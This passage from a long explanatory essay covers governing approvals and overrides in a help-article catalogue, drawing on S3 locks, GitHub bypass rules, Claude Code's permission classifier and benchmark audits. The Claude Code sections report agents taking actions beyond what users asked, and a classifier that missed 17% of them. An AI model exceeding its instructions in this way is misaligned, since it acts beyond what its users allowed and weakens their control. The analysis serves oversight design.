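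Amazon's web console adds that statement by default, so anyone with the permission can remove the file there by clicking "delete", without any extra step. Operators therefore shouldn't have this permission on their everyday accounts. The statement also can't include a reason, so a company that wants one has to collect it separately.

GitHub's equivalent is a list of who may bypass the rules. GitHub explains that its older branch protection rules don't apply to administrators unless the project chooses to include them. Under the newer "rulesets", a project lists the roles, teams or apps that can bypass the rules. In May, GitHub (2026) let projects list individual people too, noting that some customers had been creating teams just to give access to one person or service account. A named person is the better entry for the catalogue, because a team's membership can change without anyone looking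 at the list.

GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced a riskier bypass type called "exempt". An ordinary bypass is deliberate and leaves prominent signs in the audit records, whereas an exempt account skips the rules silently. GitHub intends the exemption for trusted, high-volume automation and for migrations. The catalogue's nightly job fits that description, so an operator might exempt it to get the renaming done and then forget to remove the exemption. The job could then rewrite approved pages the following week without anyone noticing.

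The strongest protection is a lock that nobody can remove before a set date. In S3's compliance mode, no user can delete or overwrite the protected version before then, including the account's root user, who normally has full access. Users can extend the period but can't shorten it. The only way to delete the version sooner is to delete the entire account. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

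Each S3 lock protects a single version of a file, so anyone with ordinary write access can still put a newer version on top. An ordinary delete request appears to succeed, but S3 only hides the file behind a marker and keeps the locked version underneath. A lock that also blocked new versions would be a mistake on a live help page. If the fee for paper invoices rose to $3, the company would have to keep displaying $2 until the lock expired.

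The company can divide its locks the same way, with the unbreakable lock on an archive copy of each approved version and its approval record, and a lock with a key on the page customers see. The operator can then correct the live page quickly but can't destroy what the editor approved. The archive lock should be fairly short, perhaps 90 days, because a page that mistakenly includes a customer's home address would otherwise stay in the archive for years. For a dispute of unknown length, S3 also has a "legal hold", which lasts until someone with the right permission removes it.

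### Renaming a product in 20,000 approved articles

If a product called Balance were renamed Orbit, the operator could turn off the protection and replace the word everywhere in minutes. Some customers would then read about "a Orbit account", and a page about invoices would refer them to the line marked "Orbit due". All 20,000 approvals would also become stale, because the texts would no longer match the hashes in the approval records. Like a forced write in Kubernetes, the change would remove the protection along with the old wording. The editors would then have to review everything anyway, or the company would have to restore the approvals without knowing whether the pages were right.

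The company could instead have the editors check every article before the change goes live. Reading only the altered sentences, at three minutes per article, would take 1,000 hours. A dozen editors would need about 83 hours each, so they would miss the Monday deadline by more than a week. People also tend to miss a rare fault among thousands of nearly identical changes.

The third option is to approve the replacement once, as a rule, and check what it does. The head of brand confirms the new name. The head of the editorial team signs an exact instruction, which replaces "Balance" with "Orbit" where it is the product's name, changes "a" to "an" where needed, and leaves quotations and button labels to an editor. A program applies the instruction to a copy of the catalogue and lists every distinct phrase it would change, with a count. "Open Balance" might appear 9,000 times and "Balance due"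 in only 30 articles. Somebody can read a few hundred phrases in an hour or two and easily spot an error such as "Orbit due".

Editors then read a random sample from the copy. If they find no faults in 300 articles, the true error rate is probably below 1%, or fewer than 200 articles. The sample doesn't replace the list of phrases, because 300 random articles have only a 36% chance of including any of the 30 that mention "Balance due".

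Suppose the program sets aside 600 articles with quotations, button labels or odd phrases, and another 100 have safety instructions that the company wants a person to read in any case. The editors' time would then be:

| | Force the change | Re-review everything | Approve the change once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles read before Monday | None | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Editors' hours, at three minutes each | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
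| Approvals afterwards | All stale | Renewed one by one | Carried over under a signed rule |

Fifty hours is just over four hours for each of a dozen editors, so they can finish on Friday.

Before the job changes the live pages, it should save each article's old text and approval record. It can start with a few hundred articles and wait an hour before doing the rest. If an editor corrects a page on Tuesday and the operator undoes the change on Wednesday by restoring Friday's copy, her correction disappears. The undo program should skip any article that someone has edited since the renaming and list it for a person to sort out.

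Approving the change once is right when the same correction applies almost everywhere and a program can find the exceptions. Forcing it is right for the fraudster's phone number, because a full phone number has only one meaning and every hour of delay could cost a customer money. The company should still do the preview and sampling, but after making the change. Re-reviewing every article is right when each one needs its own judgement. If a new law changes customers' cancellation rights, no single replacement will correct all the pages that explain them, though a search can narrow the work to pages that mention cancelling. Re-reviewing is also right if the company discovers that an editor approved articles without reading them.

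### What people do when control is tiresome

A careful override procedure does not help if operators find it so slow that they arrange never to use it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have done something close to that. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run commands without asking, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

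Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. The figure was 62% counting people who had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or turned the checks off at least once.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts. Turning off the checks isn't always reckless, since some people run the agent in an isolated environment where it can't do much damage. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, about a fifth approved requests by default and a third had become less careful over time, but 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked every time. One interviewee explained the impatience with prompts: "every 10 seconds I have to click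 something."

An operator who has to fill in a form for each of 20,000 articles will feel the same way, and will probably ask for a permanent exemption. One form for the whole renaming is much less work for the operator, and short enough for the editors to read.

### How Claude Code's automatic mode divides authority

Anthropic addressed the tiresome prompts with the classifier that checks the agent's actions in place of the user. This automatic mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

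Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks riskier actions, such as most system commands. The agent can normally read files and edit those inside the project without this check, since the user can review and reverse the edits later. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

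Some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside address, are off limits whatever the user says. The classifier blocks others unless the user has asked for that exact action. As Anthropic explains, the agent may overwrite a project's history if the user names that operation, but a request to "clean up the repo" isn't enough. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the agent can't proceed. If the classifier repeatedly blocks an agent that is running unattended, the program stops because there is no user to take over.

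Administrators can choose the starting mode for everyone or turn the automatic mode off. They can also ban actions outright, and individual developers can't undo those bans. Developers can, however, override softer blocks by adding a personal exception. A company that copies this design should check which of its own settings developers can override.

Broad instructions may lead the classifier to approve actions the operator didn't want. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said earlier covered the action. If the operator tells the nightly job to "bring the articles up to date with the new name", a model could take that as permission to rewrite whole paragraphs.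 An instruction that gives the exact words to replace leaves less room for that mistake.

In the same test, the model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which makes a model attractive for routine work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Settings that put off the decision

Yan's experiment with standing permission rules suggests that it is risky to rely on settings chosen once to replace later decisions, as operators often hope to do. Among actions that went beyond the user's request, people who had written such rules blocked a share 20.1 percentage points lower than people who reviewed each action individually. Their share was also 14.5 points lower than that of a group in which a model decided which actions to refer to the user, but this difference could be due to chance once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons.

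Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. A person approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Most of the rules (114 of 140) were "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". People in the comparison groups saw every excessive action before it could happen, and they refused more of them.

The assistant never needed private information for its task, so a "never" rule would have blocked every excessive request for it without blocking any useful action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". It was reasonable for them to want to decide later, because they didn't know what would come up. But when the assistant asked to do things that participants had said before the task it should never do, they approved 24 of 56 such actions.

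Participants also reported feeling as much in control as people in the other groups, so an operator can't rely on that feeling to tell whether the settings work. The rules saved little time. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including the time spent writing the rules, compared with 142 for people who approved everything, and the difference could be due to chance.

The simulation had no real stakes, and the four categories of action may have been too broad for anyone to commit to. "Never spend money" would have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user wanted. Yan suggests making the rules narrower and, before people choose a rule, showing them examples of what it would send back to them.

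For the catalogue, the operator needs to count the questions each rule would send to editors. "Ask an editor before changing an approved article" would produce 20,000 questions on the night of the renaming. To spare the operator one decision, editors would spend a thousand hours on small ones, and they would probably approve the changes without much thought, so the setting is less cautious than it looks. Narrower rules let the operator settle more in advance. The job may replace the product's name in ordinary sentences, it may never change a number or a date outside the fields it owns, and it must ask about button labels. Only the last rule creates work for an editor, and the preview shows how much.

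### Minimum conditions for an operator override

An operator should be able to set aside the editors' protection if the request includes all of the following:

- **A named person.** The operator signs with their own account, so that "admin" never appears as the person responsible.
- **A reason.** It has to make sense without the model's score, such as "The product is called Orbit from Monday."
- **A scope.** The request lists the articles and the exact change, and the system rejects anything outside them.
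- **A time limit.** The permission runs from Friday evening to Monday morning, say, and then ends without anyone having to remember it.
- **Notice to the reviewer.** Each editor receives one message that lists her articles and shows the old and new wording.
- **A way back.** The old texts and approval records are in the archive, and someone has already restored a few articles as a test.

For a planned change, a second person should approve the request. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes a similar procedure, "delegated bypass", for code that a rule would otherwise block. The programmer asks for permission, everyone on a designated list gets an email, and one of them approves or refuses. If nobody answers within seven days, the request expires and the code stays blocked, just as approved articles stay protected by default under the catalogue's precedence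 rule. GitHub also has an "Evaluate" mode, which records what a set of rules would have blocked without blocking anything. An operator could use a similar dry run to check whether the scope is too wide before asking for permission.

Removing the fraudster's phone number can't wait for a second signature. In such an emergency, the operator should be able to act alone, but only to hide a page or replace one exact piece of text. The editors should get notice within the hour, and a second person should check the change the next working day.

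Notifying an editor of a change is of little use if she can't act on it. If the renaming has spoiled one of her pages, she should be able to correct it or restore the old version herself. But if a change was made for legal or safety reasons, restoring the old text could do harm. In that case, she should be able to hide the page immediately and take the dispute to whoever has authority over the matter, such as the head of brand for a name or the lawyers for a withdrawn claim.

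## Reopening approved items and auditing the arrangement

An operator override handles changes that someone has already decided on, such as a new product name. It doesn't help with the roughly 600 approved articles that are wrong, because nobody knows which ones they are. The scoring model flags many of them, but it also flags about four times as many correct articles. The company needs a way to use those flags without letting a score cancel an approval.

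### How a model can challenge an approval

Under the precedence rule, a flagged article goes to a second reviewer with the reasons for the flag, which she must be able to check. A useful objection to the billing article would quote the step that says "Open Payments in the main menu", cite the release note showing that Payments moved to another page in April, and give the approval date, 3 March. A simple program can reject any objection that doesn't quote the approved version or cite any evidence.

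The article keeps its approval while the objection is open, so the nightly job still can't rewrite it. Whether customers should still see it depends on the possible harm. Suppose hiding a page for a day sends 40 customers to support, at $5 each, and 20% of objections are right. Hiding the page then makes sense only if the alleged fault, if real, would cost more than $1,000 a day. That would justify hiding a page that could get someone electrocuted, but not one with a misplaced menu.

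The second reviewer can dismiss the objection, correct the article and approve the new version, or withdraw the approval. The first editor should get a copy of the objection, since she may know why the sentence is right, but she shouldn't judge a challenge to her own work. The second reviewer's disagreement doesn't prove that the first editor made a mistake, given that the software maintainers accepted only 68% of changes their own projects had already merged. The second reviewer should therefore have to name a fault that somebody else can confirm, and the approval should stand if she would only have written the page differently.

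Once a reviewer has dismissed an objection, the job shouldn't file it again unless the text, the product or the evidence has changed. Suppose reviewers uphold 5% of groundless objections. If the job filed the same one every night for two weeks, and a different reviewer judged it each time, the chance that at least one would uphold it would be about even.

### Alerts to radiologists in Germany

Breast-cancer screening provides large-scale evidence on a similar procedure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two used a viewer with AI software. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious,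 the viewer showed an alert and marked the region. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

The software rated 3,959 scans suspicious enough for an alert and showed the alert for the 2,233 that a radiologist using the viewer had judged normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, slightly under half. As a result, 541 women were called back for more tests and 204 were diagnosed with cancer, about one for every eleven alerts shown. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the share of women called back did not rise.

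The design probably helped, because the radiologists had to reconsider fewer than 1% of the scans and had already committed to their own view. But the researchers didn't assign scans at random. Some radiologists used the AI viewer mainly for scans the software had tagged as normal, and the researchers had to correct for that. Their team included staff of Vara, which makes the software. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, so some of those women may have had treatment they didn't need.

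Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't determine how often those rejections were right, but planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up. The company can learn this about its own reviewers sooner by having a tester check a sample of dismissed objections the same week. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among scans that the software had tagged as normal, so a scan without an alert wasn't necessarily clear.

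### Other reasons to reopen an approval

Customers notice some faults that editors and models miss. One complaint should be enough to reopen an article if it describes something a reviewer can check, such as a button that isn't there. A low rating with no explanation is weaker evidence, since the customer may just dislike the fee. The company could wait for several of these in the same week before reopening the article.

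The conditions and expiry dates in the approval records will reopen other articles, but expiry takes up a lot of editors' time. If all 20,000 approvals expired after nine months, editors would spend about 370 hours a month on some 2,200 re-reviews. Short expiry periods are therefore best kept for articles that go out of date quickly.

Sometimes the company loses confidence in a reviewer. Suppose an editor approved 800 articles, and the records suggest that she rushed. Rereading them all would take 133 hours, so the company first has someone test a random sample of 60. If 2 are faulty, her work is about as good as everyone else's. If 12 are faulty, the share of faulty articles among all 800 is probably between 12% and 32%, and the company should reread the rest. Until then, the articles can stay online and the job should still leave them alone, unless they could injure someone.

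The company can also lose confidence in the standard itself, even if reviewers applied it carefully. For example, the checklist may never have included trying the steps on a phone. The company then has to reopen every article approved under that version of the checklist.

### The SWE-bench audits

The AI industry had to reopen a well-known set of approved items in this way: SWE-bench, the collection of programming problems behind the maintainers' experiment. The model sees the code and a description of what is wrong, but not the tests. Some problems were unfair because the description left out something the tests required or the tests rejected valid fixes.

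OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three developers reviewed each problem separately, and OpenAI dropped it if even one of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3%. OpenAI kept 500 of the rest and called them "Verified". AI companies used them to compare models for the next year and a half.

The first outside check of SWE-bench Verified was reassuring. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. They estimated from this that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

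OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem and still fail the tests.

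An audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified found that about 82 (59.4%) were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% rate should not be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and unfair tests make models fail, so flawed problems were bound to be common in that group. The 16% is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. If 5% of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100, or 20%.

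The same reasoning applies to the catalogue. If editors recheck only the 2,420 approved articles that the model flags, they will find that 480 of them, about 20%, are faulty. That is 2.4% of all approved articles, which is a minimum for the whole catalogue. The true figure in this example is 3%.

Rechecking failures also tends to miss problems that are too easy to pass. Their tests may be so weak that an incomplete fix gets through, or the model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the model's reasoning included details that were in the software's release notes but not in the problem description.

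In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that it withdrew the recommendation on 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and identified 249 as broken (34%).

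"Not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. OpenAI gives no breakdown of the 37 flagged tasks that they didn't count as broken, but the filter seems to have rarely flagged a task without some basis. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some of those may also be broken.

### How often flags find real errors

Earlier automated flags were less reliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, such as a photo of a tiger labelled "cheetah". They showed each suspect item to five online workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked, ranging from 15% for a set of handwritten digits, where errors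 were very rare, to 90% for a set of sound recordings.

Newer methods do better, although they deal with different material. One way to find bad exam questions is to look for those that good students get wrong more often than weak ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to nine AI benchmarks, with models as the students. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged. The paper also cites a maths benchmark on which the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after researchers removed the invalid questions.

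Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed the idea further, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They describe the chance that a model gives the official answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The chance that a very weak model gives the official answer is c, and the chance that a very strong one does is d. For each question, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

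This method flagged 874 questions. About 81% of them had a wrong answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong answer. However, another AI model classified the answers by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so these figures may overstate how often an expert would agree. The method also flags a sound question if strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as a correction.

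Because there were so many unflagged questions, the 3% that were bad come to more than 500, compared with about 700 among those flagged. In a smaller test, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) similarly found that its automated signals caught only two to four of nine flaws that experts had identified, although nine is too few for a reliable rate.

Land and Bikel also found a scoring model that agreed with 78% of the flagged wrong answers on one group of benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They can't tell why, but those answers may have been in its training data. Similarly, if a company trains its scoring model on its editors' decisions, the model may learn the editors' mistakes as well as their skill, and then give high scores to articles that contain those mistakes.

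### Sampling approved articles at random

To find errors that its editors and its model both miss, the company has to check articles that neither has flagged. It should draw a random sample from all approved articles, including those with high scores.

If a share p of the approved articles is faulty, the chance that n random articles include no faulty ones is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is just under 5%. So if a tester checks 300 random articles and finds no faults, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. If the tester finds one fault, that limit rises to about 1.6%. If 3% were faulty, the tester would find about nine, so checking 300 articles is a quick way to learn whether the catalogue is much better or worse than expected.

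A more precise estimate takes more work. To estimate a rate near p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the company needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 3% and m = 1 percentage point, n is about 1,100. At ten minutes per article, the check takes about 190 hours, or 16 hours for each of a dozen editors. The company could spread the work over a year by checking just over 90 articles a month. It should check all of the 100 or so articles with safety instructions.

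An ordinary re-review isn't accurate enough for the audit. If the reviewers catch 70% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of sound articles, as in the 1,000-draft test, they will report faults in about 7% of the articles when only 3% are faulty. Most of the faults they report won't be real. The audit needs someone to follow every step in the product, and a second person to confirm each fault.

The sample also shows how well the model finds faults that editors miss. Among 1,100 articles, the tester should find about 33 faulty ones, and the company can count how many of those the model had flagged. If it flagged 13, its catch rate on these faults is about 40%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 25% to 57%. This estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the model catches far fewer than 80% of the faults that editors miss.

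### Reading the override figures

The company should also record how each objection ends, how long the reviewer took and, for a sample, who was right. Suppose the model files 600 objections in three months and reviewers uphold 90 of them, or 15%. A tester checks all 90 and finds 80 real faults, then checks 100 of the 510 dismissed objections and finds faults in 8. That suggests about 41 faults among all the dismissed objections, so the model was right about 121 times, or 20% of the time rather than 15%, and the reviewers upheld only about two-thirds of its correct objections.

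The same rate of dismissals can therefore mean very different things, depending on what the tester finds:

| Reviewers' decisions | What the tester finds | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss nearly every objection | The articles are sound | The model lacks information or flags too much |
| Dismiss nearly every objection | Many articles are faulty | The reviewers aren't checking |
| Uphold nearly every objection | The articles were faulty | The original approvals were careless or are out of date |
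| Uphold nearly every objection | The articles were sound | The reviewers are deferring to the model |

Bank regulators in the United States used to recommend something similar. Their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, covered cases in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. In its version of the guidance, one of the regulators, the FDIC (2024), advised banks to examine the reasons for these overrides and track how they turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model often needs revision. In the catalogue, if reviewers keep dismissing objections to the sentence about the 25th and the tester keeps agreeing with them, the company should give the model the support team's notes.

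SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced it and doesn't discuss overrides. The new guidance isn't enforceable and excludes generative and agentic AI. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems. The old advice is still sensible, but it treats overrides mainly as evidence about the model. The table shows that they can also reveal a problem with the reviewers.

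The company should count the drafts an editor rejects after the model passed them separately from those she passes after the model flagged them. In the 1,000-draft test, the editor was usually right when she passed a draft the model had flagged and usually wrong when she rejected one it had passed, a difference that a single "override rate" would hide. The company should also keep separate counts of operators' overrides and of the articles that editors had to correct afterwards.

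Review times help explain the other figures. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans the software rated highly suspicious and 30 seconds on scans it left unclassified. Reviewers should likewise need more time for an article with an objection than for an ordinary one. If they dismiss objections in under a minute, they probably aren't opening the product to check.

The people who run the audit shouldn't be checking their own work. The new bank guidance keeps "effective challenge", which calls for reviewers with enough expertise, independence and influence to get things changed. Under it, the rigour of the review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation, so a small company doesn't need a separate department. It could borrow a tester from another team, as long as neither the operator nor the editors choose which articles to check.

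SR 11-7 called for a review at least once a year, but its replacement leaves the timing to each bank. A yearly audit may come too late if the model or the material changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography software at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, the live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the software needed a new threshold. The company should repeat the 300-article check after it installs a new scoring model, redesigns the product or changes the review checklist.

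The company should also decide in advance what audit result would make it change the precedence rule. At the error rates assumed for the current model, a flag on an approved article is more likely to be right than wrong once about 11% of approved articles are faulty. If the audit finds that 3% are faulty, the rule can stay. If it finds that 15% of approved billing articles are faulty, the company should put every flagged billing article at the top of the review list and find out why its editors approved so many faulty ones.
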